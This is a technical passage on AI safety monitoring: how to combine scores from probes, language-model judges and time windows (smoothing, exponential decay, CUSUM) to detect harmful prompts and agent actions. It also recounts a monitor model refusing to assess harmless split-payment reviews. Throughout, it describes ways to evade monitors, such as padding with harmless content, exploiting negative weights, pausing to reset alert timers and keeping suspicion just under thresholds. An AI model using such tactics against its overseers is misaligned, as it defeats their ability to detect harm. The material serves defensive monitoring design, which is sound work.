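The team tried many pairs of thresholds on validation data to find the lowest error rate at each cost. One setting had a lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Past a certain point, sending more cases to the language model made the results worse, because the probe was more reliable than the language model when it was confident. These comparisons are tentative, given the wide error bars mentioned earlier.

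### Spending an audit budget

A similar search can include the cost of human review. Researchers worked through an example using a probe and a black-box monitor, which is a language model that reads only text. The operator could spend an average of 1 unit per harmless output. The probe cost almost nothing, and each call to the black-box monitor cost 1 unit. In the best plan, the system called the black-box monitor when the probe's score was in a middle range, which happened for 19.6% of harmless outputs. This left an average of 0.804 units per harmless output, enough to audit 4% of them at about 20 units each.

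To find this plan, the researchers tried many middle ranges. For each one, they used kernel densities to estimate likelihood ratios from the available scores, then audited outputs from the highest ratio down until the money ran out. The best plan audited about 94% of the harmful outputs. Trying every option is practical for two to four monitors, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of monitors.

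The fitted rule can rank lower monitor scores above higher ones, which looks wrong but can have a good reason. In that study, it would audit some outputs with a score of 7.2 before others with higher scores. A judge might give 10 mainly to openly labelled security exercises and 7 to real attackers who disguise their aims. If that pattern is real and stable, the Neyman–Pearson lemma supports auditing the 7s first.

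A critic replied that the pattern may be neither. The estimates come from a limited sample, deployment traffic may differ from it, and a model trying to avoid detection could adapt to the rule. The critic wanted a guarantee that a higher score would never make an audit less likely. The researchers suggested widening the kernels. Increasing the widths from at most 0.32 to 0.8 made the decision boundary monotone, meaning raising a score could no longer cancel an audit. Recall on the fitted data fell only from 93.8% to 93.2%.

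In the two-monitor example, the weights of 3.3 and −1.7 catch 46% of attacks when the correlation is 0.8. If the correlation disappears after deployment, the same weights catch only 16%, even after the operator resets the threshold to keep false positives at 1%. A rule that forbids negative weights would use the probe alone and catch 37% in both situations. The negative weight also lets attackers lower the combined score by adding text that raises the judge's score but not the probe's.

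### Monotone constraints

In logistic regression, the designer can enforce monotonicity by requiring every weight to be zero or more. Many tree and network methods have equivalent constraints. Malware researchers have studied these constraints because attackers often add harmless code to a malicious program. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows that a monotone classifier is safe from an attacker who can only increase its inputs.

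A combination of monitor scores doesn't automatically get this protection. A probe that averages over a transcript gives a lower score when the attacker adds padding, and a monotone rule passes that drop on to the final score. The monitors' scores must also not fall when someone adds content.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes an Android malware detector with both properties. The detector converts each feature of an app, such as a permission, into a list of numbers and takes the maximum at each position across all the lists. A monotone network then turns those maxima into a score. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower one. The detector withstood all five kinds of attack tested, including attacks by someone with full knowledge of it. The tests covered only added content, so an attacker who removes or disguises malicious features might still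 succeed.

Monotone rules have usually been less accurate than unconstrained ones, because they can't lower a risk score in response to harmless features. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier monotone detector that lost about 13% of its detection rate. Their own monotone detector matched the best detectors on clean data, which they attribute to leaving the first part of the network unconstrained.

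The designer can also constrain only some inputs. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) separates features that attackers can change easily from those that are hard to change. The easily changed features may influence borderline cases, but they can't clear a case that the classifier labels malicious with high confidence. For an AI monitor, a signed contract for a security test could reasonably lower the score if the operator has verified it, but a user's statement that such a contract exists should have much less effect.

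### Fusion in intrusion detection

In *Bayesian Event Classification for Intrusion Detection* (2003), Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues monitored system calls, the requests that programs make to an operating system. Four models scored each call's arguments, for instance by the length of a file name or its mix of characters. The usual method was to add the scores and compare the total with a threshold. The team replaced this sum with a Bayesian network, a belief network of the kind described in the previous section, and compared the two methods.

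The Bayesian network accounted for how reliable each model was and how the models affected one another. For example, a short file name has too few characters to test their mix reliably, so the network gave that test less weight. When both methods caught every attack, the network raised half as many false alarms as the other method. All the false alarms it avoided involved short strings.

Kruegel and colleagues used their expertise to set the network's probabilities before the test, so their result supports modelling the monitors' weaknesses more than it supports fitting weights to data. No fixed set of weights could have made the same correction, because the right weight depended on the length of the string. The attacks in the test exploited only four programs and came from a 1999 dataset that already had critics. In a follow-up, *Anomalous System Call Detection*, Mutz, Valeur and colleagues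 argued that a simple weighted sum is unreliable because individual scores often contradict one another.

ProvFusion, the provenance-graph detector from 2026, offers more support for weighted sums. Seven combinations of its three scores vote on each item: each score on its own, the sum of the highest two, the sum of all three, and softmax-weighted versions of those two sums. Yang and colleagues compared ProvFusion with other detectors on six datasets, counting malicious items such as files and programs.

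| Method | Malicious items found, average | False positives, average |
|---|---|---|
| ProvFusion | 24.8 | 6.2 |
| Velox, the next-best detector | 7.2 | 136.5 |
| Velox and MAGIC, scores combined linearly | 8.2 | 256.8 |

One dataset supplied 91 of the 149 items that ProvFusion found, so the averages exaggerate its usual lead. The last row shows that combining scores can give very poor results. MAGIC alone raised thousands of false alarms on every dataset, and the combined score still had part of this problem.

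The team then kept ProvFusion's three scores and changed only the method of combining them. They tried 7,999 sets of weights for a plain weighted sum and reported the best for each dataset. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best sums averaged 0.40 and the vote averaged 0.41. The best weights differed between datasets, and an operator could find them only with labelled attacks from the system being monitored. The vote needs no labelled attacks because its thresholds are set from harmless data.

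More flexible methods usually did worse. An isolation forest rated percentile scores of 0.98, 0.50 and 0.11 as more anomalous than 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98, because the first combination was rarer. The forest had no examples of attacks, so it could estimate only how unusual a combination was among harmless items. The likelihood ratio also depends on how common the combination is among attacks. This failure differs from the one in the audit dispute. A monotone rule avoids it without requiring that second estimate.

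### When the labelled attacks are few or unrepresentative

The main objection to learned combinations is that operators have few real attacks to learn from, often rely on synthetic ones, and will face different attacks in future.

A simple rule can be fitted fairly well with few labelled attacks. Suppose the operator has plenty of harmless data but only 20 labelled attacks. In the two-monitor example with independent errors, weights fitted to those 20 attacks catch about 46% of similar attacks, almost the same as the ideal weights. If the same total signal is spread over 20 monitors, recall falls to about 39%, because the fit must estimate 20 weights from the same 20 attacks. Kernel densities, trees and networks are much more flexible, so they generally need more examples.

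Unrepresentative training examples are a more serious problem. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, an attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of the attacks inside very long ones. Training the same design on long prompts was 22 times as expensive but reduced the misses to 1.3%, so the high miss rate came from the short training prompts and not from a limit of the attention mechanism.

Synthetic attacks may mislead a fit in less obvious ways. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, a single model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's side of the decomposition transcripts and simulated the tools. Weights fitted to these transcripts would reflect how monitors score Gemma 4's imitation of an agent. Pramod and colleagues expect benchmark results to overestimate real safety, because nobody can list every harmful aim in advance and real attackers can be more inventive. Human red-teaming, as in Anthropic's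 tests, produces more realistic attacks, but it can also miss some. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks in the version with two language models, but experts outside the programme later did.

A fixed rule isn't neutral, even when there are no good examples to learn from. A plain mean assumes that every monitor deserves equal weight against future attacks. To compare it with a learned combination, suppose that a new kind of attack raises the judge's score by 2 and leaves the probe's unchanged, that the monitors' errors are independent, and that the false-positive rate is 1%.

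| Weights (probe, judge) | Recall on familiar attacks | Recall on the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1, fitted | 46% | 8% |
| 1.5 and 1, a compromise | 46% | 11% |
| 1 and 1, equal | 42% | 18% |

Compared with equal weights, the fitted weights raise recall by about 4 points on familiar attacks and lower it by about 10 on the new kind. Equal weights therefore catch more attacks overall if the new kind makes up more than about 30% of future attacks. An operator who expects fewer can still move the weights towards equality, for instance by adding a penalty to the fit that grows as the weights move apart. In this example, doing so lowers recall on familiar attacks by less than 1 point.

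## Combining scores within one prompt or agent run

The learned combinations above used a few scores from different monitors, but a single probe can produce a million scores for one long prompt, and the operator has to reduce them to one verdict. The most successful rules average the scores over each short stretch of tokens and then take the highest average.

### The Gemini probe comparison

Kramár and colleagues ran the most detailed test of such rules, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Nearly all of their 3,175 training prompts were short, single messages, but the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team built long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or between code repositories, and long harmless prompts by adding repositories to an ordinary coding question.

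The simplest rule is the plain mean of the token scores. Another rule updates a moving average E after every token and returns its highest value, where s_j is the score of token j:

E_j = 0.5 s_j + 0.5 E_(j−1), then f = max_j E_j

A rule called MultiMax uses several heads, each of which learns its own way of scoring tokens. It finds each head's highest score and adds them up:

f = Σ_h max_j s_(h,j)

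The team selected a fourth rule for its further experiments. This probe learns a weight a_j for each token as well as a score. For one head, the rule takes the weighted mean of every ten consecutive tokens and returns the highest:

m_t = Σ a_j s_j / Σ a_j, summing from j = t − 9 to t, then f = max_t m_t

| Rule | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
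|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Weighted ten-token mean, then maximum | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The mean fails because harmless tokens dilute the scores of harmful ones. If the 100 tokens of a harmful request each score 6 points more than harmless tokens, they raise the mean of a 900,000-token prompt by only 0.0007. Learned weights don't reliably solve this, as the attention probe's misses in the previous section showed.

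Dilution can matter at much shorter lengths too. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared rules for detecting made-up facts in language models' answers. For one model, the maximum beat the mean by 8.1 points of AUC when answers were limited to 256 tokens, and by 12.1 points when the limit was 1,024. For a second model, the lead was much smaller and did not grow with the limit.

The moving average detects nearly all the long attacks, but a single token can easily distort it because the newest token gets half the weight. If one harmless token scores 10 among tokens that score −1, the moving average jumps to 4.5. A harmful request whose tokens all score 5 brings it to almost 5, so only a threshold in the narrow gap between those values separates the two. An unweighted ten-token mean gives 0.1 for the lone token and 5 for the request. The selected rule is less predictable because its weights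 are learned, and one token can still dominate if it gets nearly all the weight in its window.

MultiMax doesn't smooth scores, so with 20 heads and 900,000 tokens, a harmless prompt has 18 million chances to get a high score. A version with 10 heads flagged only 7.8% of long harmless prompts and missed 0.4% of long attacks. Results for this kind of probe varied widely between training runs, so the 82% is best read as a warning of what can happen rather than a typical rate.

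The table doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing, because the selected probe differs from the moving-average probe in more than its window. It first passes the activations through a small neural network, which the linear probe lacks. The team also trained a probe with ten-token windows but used each head's single highest token at test time. It missed 1.7% of long attacks, the same as the moving average, and flagged 1.9% of long harmless prompts instead of 13.6%. Smoothing during training may therefore reduce isolated spikes in a probe's scores, even if the operator later removes the smoothing.

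The two columns for harmless prompts show the effect of length. The team set every threshold on short prompts, where all four rules had similar false-positive rates. On long prompts, the rate fell for the mean, nearly doubled for the selected rule and rose more than seventyfold for MultiMax. A stricter threshold reduces the moving average's false positives but makes it miss more attacks. When the team gave missed attacks a fifth of their previous weight in choosing thresholds, the moving average flagged 4.2% of long harmless prompts and missed 4.8% of long attacks. The selected rule flagged 0.4% and missed 10.0%.

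Small differences in miss rate between the better rules mean little. The reported rates are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, where 1.7% would be four missed attacks and 3.0% would be seven. The selected rule was also statistically tied with a design from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and also arrived at rules that take maxima over tokens.

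The selected probe handled long prompts well but was not reliable against other attacks. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. The moving average missed only 5% of the multi-message attacks but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

The selected rule is easy to run as tokens arrive. For each head, the software needs to keep only the values for the last ten tokens and the highest mean so far.

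### How much smoothing helps

Cunningham and colleagues studied smoothing more directly when they trained the linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. During training, they replaced each token's logit with the mean of the latest M logits:

z̄_t = (1/M) Σ z_(t−k), summing from k = 0 to M − 1

Among the values of M tested at a fixed refusal rate, the probe missed the fewest recorded jailbreaks with a window of around 16 tokens. It missed more with much shorter or longer windows.

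A simple model shows why both extremes do badly. Suppose harmful text raises 16 consecutive token scores by 1.5 each, and every score varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 1. For the window that best covers the harmful text, the table compares the rise in the mean score with the mean's random variation.

| Window (tokens) | Rise in the mean | Standard deviation of the mean | Ratio |
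|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 64 | 0.38 | 0.125 | 3 |
| 256 | 0.09 | 0.063 | 1.5 |

A longer window reduces random variation, but once it is longer than the harmful passage, it also includes harmless tokens that dilute the signal. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the threshold for the highest window score has to be about 4.75 standard deviations above normal to keep false alarms at 1%. Only the 16-token window usually reaches that threshold. Neighbouring tokens in real text have correlated scores, so smoothing removes less variation than the table suggests.

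When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window, because the software then needs to store only one number between tokens. For independent scores, a moving average that gives each new score a weight of α reduces random variation as much as a plain mean of (2 − α)/α scores. The Gemini study's α of 0.5 is equivalent to averaging only three scores, while an α of 0.1 is equivalent to averaging 19. Readers therefore need to know α to tell how much a monitor smooths its scores.

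Cunningham and colleagues also changed how the probe learns from its labels. Each label covers a whole exchange, although the harmful part may start late. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe to give that paragraph a 50% chance of harm. The team instead used softmax weights, which concentrate training where the probe's smoothed score is highest and give the harmless opening little influence. Smoothing and softmax weighting each reduced successful attacks, and the combination worked best. Training on the highest score so far did worse, perhaps because each update then uses only one position.

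Requiring several high windows may help further. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that averages the eight highest 16-token means. On chemical-weapons requests to a Llama model, the rule scored 81%, compared with 79% for Anthropic's rule and 70% for DeepMind's. The scores are a version of AUC that emphasises false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The lead over Anthropic's rule on Llama was within the variation between training runs, though two other models showed small gains in the same direction. The eight windows can overlap, so a single passage of 23 tokens can supply all of them, and the rule may partly be a way of smoothing over a slightly longer stretch.

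No rule was best on every test. DeepMind's rule scored highest on one biology test with a Gemma model, at 97% against 95% for the new rule. On general conversations of about 300 tokens, the plain mean sometimes scored highest, as might be expected when there is little harmless text to dilute the signal. He and colleagues also found that long expert discussions full of technical terms still caused false alarms, which smoothing can't remove because the scores stay high for many tokens.

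Some probes avoid combining token scores by using only the last token of the prompt, by which point the model has processed the whole prompt. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested such probes on three small open models and found that they missed 13% to 36% of jailbreaks. In every missed case where Doda could locate the original harmful request inside the prompt, the probe scored that request as harmful, but the score had dropped by the last token.

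Taking the maximum over all tokens caught every jailbreak but also flagged every prompt in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. The test kept the usual threshold of 0.5, which is a poor choice for a maximum, so maxima may still contain useful information. Doda did better by building one model of how activations change from token to token in harmful prompts and another for harmless prompts, then checking which fitted a given prompt better. On Llama, this caught 98% of jailbreaks and flagged 9.5% of the harmless prompts, while the last-token probe caught 72% and flagged 23%. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic. Its score is an average over the user's text, so heavy padding could dilute it.

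### Scoring each step or the whole run

For AI agents, the monitor often scores steps, usually single actions or exchanges, instead of tokens. *AgentDoG* (2026) tests some safety models by giving them one exchange at a time and labelling the whole run unsafe if any exchange is unsafe. This takes the maximum of yes-or-no scores, so longer harmless runs are more likely to raise a false alarm.

The alternative is to give a language-model judge the whole run and ask for one score. The judge can compare an action with a much earlier instruction, and the operator doesn't have to combine step scores. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov (2026) found in *Control OSWorld* that a judge given whole runs caught 97% of harmful ones at a false-positive rate of 3%, compared with 71% for the highest step score. However, the step scores had to cross the threshold before the harm was complete.

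More context does not always help. *StepShield* (2026) varied how many steps a judge received and measured how often it detected misbehaviour early, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge scored 0.52 with only the current step, 0.59 with the last five and 0.55 with the full history. The full history also increased the time per judgement from 510 to 850 milliseconds. These runs had at most 20 steps and the differences are small, so five steps is unlikely to be best in every setting. But the pattern resembles the one for tokens, where a moderate window also did better than either extreme.

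### Suspicion scores in long runs

A whole-run judge can become unreliable when the run is long. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, as judges of an agent that reads a user's emails and pays the user's debts. The judges scored each run from 1 to 5. The team extended the runs to more than 50,000 tokens by adding email and file searches, and inserted four kinds of violation:

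- The agent pays an address that differs by one letter from the correct one.
- It pays the wrong person for a role, such as Olivia when a file names Jake as the logistics lead.
- It splits a large prohibited payment into several smaller ones.
- It takes money from a budget category that the user ruled out.

The main measure was the suspicion gap, the mean score of harmful runs minus the mean score of matching harmless ones. Beyond 30,000 tokens, the standard judges tended to score harmless runs higher than harmful ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was close to zero in runs over 50,000 tokens. Losing the gap is a bigger problem than a general rise in scores. If harmful and harmless long runs both score one point higher, the operator can raise the threshold for long runs, but changing the threshold can't restore a lost gap.

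The team's remedy is to have a model first extract a ledger from the whole run, a short structured record of the relevant facts, such as who was supposed to receive a payment and who did. A separate judge then scores only the ledger. With Sonnet 4.5, this kept the gap above 1.5 points for most of the violations in runs of over 50,000 tokens.

The neutral wording of the extraction stage also avoided refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused to assess any split-payment run below 40,000 tokens, apparently because the request resembled one for help with money laundering. But the wording sometimes made the ledger so neutral that the second judge didn't recognise the pattern as harmful. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex violations.

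The comparison favours the ledger, because its extraction instructions listed what to check for each violation, while the standard judge had only general instructions to look for suspicious behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowing the type of attack in advance, and an operator often won't know it.

The 30,000-token limit is also uncertain. In the misspelt-address runs, added material made up 10% of the text just below that length and 47% just above it, so the runs above the limit contained much more irrelevant text as well as being longer. The irrelevant text can't fully explain the result, because the gap also collapsed in the split-payment runs, where added material was less than 11% of the text at every length. None of the tested models is current, and newer ones may handle longer runs.

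Any summary can also leave out the evidence that matters. *TRACE* (2026) describes the difficulty as selecting rare safety cues from long, noisy runs without reducing them to brittle summaries. An operator who uses a ledger should keep the original run so a reviewer can check what the extraction missed.

### Choosing the window and the threshold

The evidence supports averaging scores over windows about as long as the monitor's score stays high during a real attack, taking the highest average, and setting the threshold on harmless cases of similar length. This duration may be much shorter than the harmful text, and an operator can measure it on labelled attacks.

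If the signal's duration varies, the operator can run several windows at once. In the model above, windows of 4, 16 and 64 tokens lose at most 29% of the best possible ratio for any signal lasting between 4 and 64 tokens. The operator then has to divide the permitted false alarms among the three windows. Using several windows may also suit agent steps. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, the harmful stretch was typically five times as long for decomposition attacks as for prompt injections, so a single window would fit one type of attack badly.

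Stricter thresholds for longer prompts reduce recall, as they do with the plain maximum. With the 16-token window, recall for the signal in the table falls from roughly 89% to 65% when the prompt grows from 10,000 to a million tokens.

Short windows can't detect harm that depends on distant parts of a run. Three payments of $3,100 may each look ordinary, and if enough unrelated work separates them, no short window contains more than one. Detecting the pattern requires a record kept for the whole run, such as a ledger of every payment.

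## Combining fast, session and historical windows

A ledger can connect payments that are far apart within one run. If an operator also scores the last few actions and the account's history, the three windows overlap, so a single event can raise all three scores.

### One event in three windows

Suppose the fast window covers the last 10 actions, the session so far has 200, and the account's history has 10,000. Each window's score is the mean of its action scores, measured in standard deviations above normal. An action that scores 5 raises the fast mean by 0.5, the session mean by 0.025 and the historical mean by 0.0005. Ten actions later it has left the fast window, but it stays in the session mean until the session ends and in the historical mean for as long as the operator keeps the data.

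The double counting is worse if each window's score is the highest action score in that window. On a scale from 0 to 1, one action that scores 0.9 can give all three windows a score of 0.9. Noisy-OR then gives 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, although all three scores come from the same action.

Nested windows also share random variation. If action scores are independent, the means of two nested windows with m and n actions (m ≤ n) have a correlation of √(m/n). This is only 0.22 for windows of 10 and 200 actions, but the correlation between session and history is 0.5 for an account in its fourth equally long session. In the account's first session, the two windows are identical. Real scores are more correlated than the formula suggests, because one harmless security test can raise every score for an hour.

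The operator can avoid counting an action more than once by using windows that don't overlap. The fast window then covers the last 10 actions, the session window covers the 190 before them, and the historical window ends where the session began. However, an attack that crosses a boundary gets split between two windows, and a customer whose work always looks odd will still raise all three scores.

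### Exponential decay

Exponential decay replaces the hard edge of a window with a gradual loss of weight. It uses the same kind of moving average as the token probes, but derives the weight of each new score x_t from a half-life:

E_t = a E_(t−1) + (1 − a) x_t, where a = 2^(−1/h)

Here h is the half-life, the number of steps after which a score counts half as much as a new one. With a half-life of 100 steps, a score from 200 steps ago has a quarter of the weight of the newest score. Keeping several such averages with different half-lives takes little memory or compute.

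The half-life of the running average determines which attacks stand out. The table compares the effect of a single step that scores 5 with that of a lasting rise of 0.5 in every score. Both effects are measured in standard deviations of the running average, assuming independent scores.

| Half-life (steps) | Effect of one score of 5 | Eventual effect of a lasting rise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
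| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 8.5 |

A short half-life suits the sudden incident in case A, and a long one suits the slow campaign in case B. With the long half-life, the average takes 100 steps to cover half of its eventual rise.

Designers can measure a score's age in actions or in clock time, and an attacker can exploit either. If the half-life is 100 actions, 1,000 harmless actions reduce an old score's weight about a thousandfold. If the half-life is one hour, waiting ten hours has the same effect. Keeping one average of each kind forces the attacker to both take the harmless actions and wait.

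### NIDES

An early intrusion detector from SRI International compared a short-term profile of each user's behaviour with a long-term one, giving less weight to older activity in both. Javitz and Valdes (1994), in *The NIDES Statistical Component*, suggested a half-life of about 100 audit records (log entries of computer activity) for the short-term profile and 30 days for the long-term one. They measured the short-term half-life in records for most activity so that the profile would not empty overnight or at weekends. Three measures of activity volume used clock time instead, with half-lives of 1, 10 and 60 minutes.

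NIDES calculated its overall score in four steps:

1. For each measure, such as the files a user opened, it calculated how far the short-term profile differed from the long-term one.
2. It compared that difference with the user's past differences. Some difference is normal, because a person's work in any one hour is narrower than their work over several months.
3. It converted the result to a score S on a common scale. A difference that only 5% of past differences matched or exceeded became 1.96, and no score could exceed 4.
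4. It averaged the squares of the scores: T² = (S₁² + S₂² + … + S_n²)/n.

SRI's documents sometimes call T² a sum of squares, but the formula divides by n. With a fixed set of measures, dividing by n doesn't change the alarms, because NIDES set its thresholds from past values of T². The square root of T² is the power mean with p = 2.

Squaring gives large scores more weight, but it does not prevent dilution. Suppose one measure reaches the maximum of 4 and the rest behave normally, so that their squares average 1. With 12 measures, T² is (16 + 11)/12, or 2.25. If the measures were independent, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate would be 2.18, so T² would just exceed it. With 24 measures, T² would be 1.63 and the threshold 1.79, so the same signal would usually go unnoticed.

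In *Detecting Unusual Program Behavior Using the Statistical Component*, Anderson, Lunt and colleagues (1995) adapted NIDES to detect one program running under another's name. They removed 12 of the 24 measures, mostly ones that never varied or never appeared in the data, and concluded that these had been diluting the score. At a half-life of one record, detections of the first disguised program at the strictest threshold rose only from 29 to 32, and results for the second were slightly worse.

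Shortening the half-life from 2 records to 0.1 made much more difference, raising detections at the strictest threshold from 41 to 73. With a half-life of 0.1, the short-term profile contains almost nothing except the current record. But the test favoured short half-lives, because Anderson and colleagues inserted only one or four disguised records at a time. They expected longer half-lives to do better against longer episodes.

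### Separate thresholds and paired windows

NIDES combined many measures into one score. An operator can instead give each window its own threshold and raise an alarm when any window's score crosses its threshold. If the fast, session and historical windows each raise false alarms in a third of 1% of cases, the combined false alarm rate cannot exceed 1%, however much their false alarms overlap. Overlap brings the rate below the sum of the three, because one harmless event may trigger two windows, so the operator can lower the thresholds slightly after measuring the combined rate.

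A fast threshold of 0.85 and a historical threshold of 0.50 would catch both invented accounts. Case A has a fast score of 0.90, and case B has a historical score of 0.55.

Requiring windows to agree has the opposite effect. If the fast and session scores must both reach 0.40, case B meets the requirement with 0.45 and 0.50. Case A does not, because the harmless start of the session keeps its session score at 0.30, so the theft is missed.

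Requiring windows to agree works better when the designer chooses the windows and thresholds together, as Google's *Alerting on SLOs* does for failures in online services. In its example, a service is allowed to fail on 0.1% of requests over 30 days, an allowance called the error budget. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by 0.1%, so at a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts 30 days. An alert fires when the burn rate passes the same threshold in both a long window and a short one.

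| Long window | Short window | Burn rate threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | Call an engineer now |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | Call an engineer now |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | Open a ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | Open a ticket |

The thresholds follow from the share of the budget allowed in each window. Using 2% of a 720-hour budget in one hour is 14.4 times too fast, since 0.02 × 720 = 14.4. The short window is a twelfth as long as the long one in every row.

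A long window and a short window each correct a fault in the other. A 10-minute window that alerts whenever the error rate reaches 0.1% could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its target. A 36-hour window doesn't fire for such brief errors and still detects a total outage in about two minutes, but its alert continues for 36 hours after the repair. With the one-hour and five-minute pair, an error rate of 15% triggers the alert after about five minutes, and the alert stops about five minutes after the errors do.

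The short window rarely delays the alert. A long average rises only when new activity is riskier than the activity leaving the window, so the recent score is usually high when the long average crosses its threshold.

Google advises against a simpler rule that triggers an alert only if the score stays above its threshold for a set time. If a service failed completely for five minutes out of every ten, a rule requiring ten minutes would never trigger an alert, although each failure would use almost 12% of the month's error budget. An attacker could similarly pause to reset a timer on an AI monitor.

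For security work, this design needs to change so that a case stays in the review queue after the short-window score falls. An engineer wants a service alert to stop when the service recovers, but the harm from a stolen password file remains after the upload ends. Software can still use the short-window score to decide whether to interrupt an agent now.

Combining windows also works poorly for new accounts. If an account has only ten recorded actions, one odd action dominates every window. Small services have a similar problem. If a service handles only ten requests an hour, one failure uses 13.9% of its monthly error budget, so Google suggests grouping small services that could fail together. The operator could likewise compare a new account with other new accounts until it has enough history of its own.

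### Cumulative sums

Windows and half-lives require the designer to guess how long an attack will last. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up excess suspicion from whatever moment it begins:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the new score in standard deviations above normal, and k is an allowance that the rule subtracts at every step. An alarm sounds when S exceeds a level H. With k = 0.25, scores of 0.2, 1.1, −0.3, 0.9 and 1.4 give S = 0, 0.85, 0.30, 0.95 and 2.10. Harmless scores average 0, so S tends to fall by 0.25 per step and keeps returning to zero. If the average score rises to 0.5 and stays there, S climbs by 0.25 per step on average.

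The floor at zero keeps past good behaviour from diluting a later rise in scores. Suppose an account takes 1,000 harmless steps and then its scores rise by 0.5. After 31 more steps, the mean over the whole record has risen by only 0.015, half its standard deviation. The CUSUM was near zero when the rise began, and would have been however long the harmless record was. A reviewer can also estimate roughly when the change began from the last step at which S was zero.

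This comparison of CUSUM with a single-step threshold sets both to raise one false alarm per 1,000 harmless steps on average. If harmless scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the single-step threshold is 3.09. If every score then rises by 0.5, a score crosses the threshold when it would have exceeded 2.59 without the increase, which has a probability of 0.48%. The average wait for an alarm is therefore 1/0.0048, or about 208 steps.

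For CUSUM, *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) gives Siegmund's approximation to the average number of steps before an alarm:

ARL = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

ARL is the average run length, Δ is the average score minus k, and b is H + 1.166. With k = 0.25 and H = 8.6, b is 9.77. During harmless activity, Δ is −0.25 and the formula gives (132 − 4.88 − 1)/0.125, or about 1,000 steps. After the rise, Δ is +0.25 and the formula gives (0.01 + 4.88 − 1)/0.125, or about 31 steps. CUSUM therefore detects this attack almost seven times as fast as the single-step threshold.

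The approximation is accurate for small changes like this one. Chen, Yang and Yao checked it by simulation in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components* (2018), for a chart with k = 0.5 and a false alarm every 200 steps. For a rise of 0.5, the formula predicted 21.72 steps and the simulation gave 21.67.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the rise the designer most wants to detect. Among charts with the same false-alarm rate, this choice detects that rise fastest. The table gives the average number of steps to an alarm for several lasting rises, with every rule set to one false alarm per 1,000 steps.

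| Lasting rise | Single-step threshold | CUSUM, k = 0.25 | CUSUM, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 208 | 31 | 39 |
| 1 | 55 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

CUSUM is much worse than a single-step threshold at catching a single spike. If one step scores 5 and the next steps are normal, the single-step threshold of 3.09 catches the spike immediately. A CUSUM that starts from zero with k = 0.25 jumps to 4.75, little more than half its alarm level, then drifts back to zero in about 19 steps. The spike would have to exceed 8.85 to trigger the alarm by itself.

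Running both rules together slows detection only slightly. If each rule is allowed one false alarm per 2,000 steps, the single-step threshold rises to 3.29 and the CUSUM level to about 9.9. The pair still detects the spike immediately, and it detects the lasting rise of 0.5 in at most about 36 steps on average, compared with 31 for CUSUM alone.

A stricter limit on false alarms also increases CUSUM's detection delay less than the single-step threshold's. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that when x_t − k is a log-likelihood ratio, the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the alarm level, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. In the example, reducing false alarms to one per 10,000 steps lengthens CUSUM's delay from 31 steps to 49, and the single-step threshold's from 208 to about 1,550.

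These figures hold only if the scores are independent. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, harmless runs of high scores become common, and false alarms may be ten to twenty times as frequent. The operator should then set H by running the rule on recorded harmless activity. Javitz and Valdes did the same with T², because audit records are known to depend on one another.

An attacker who knows k can still pad the attack with harmless steps. A harmful step that scores 2 adds 1.75 to S, and seven average harmless steps remove that increase. To stay hidden, the attacker has to keep the average score close to or below k, which slows the attack. How much that helps the operator depends on how long each step takes. Thirty-one steps may take a few minutes if each step is an action, but a month if each is a daily account score.

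### Sums and maxima over many streams

An operator may run a separate CUSUM for each monitor or account and then need one alarm for all of them. Liu, Zhang and Mei compare two simple rules in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (2016). The first raises an alarm when the highest CUSUM passes a threshold. The second, which Mei proposed in 2010, uses the sum of all the CUSUMs instead. The first rule works well when a change affects one or very few streams, and the second works well only when it affects many.

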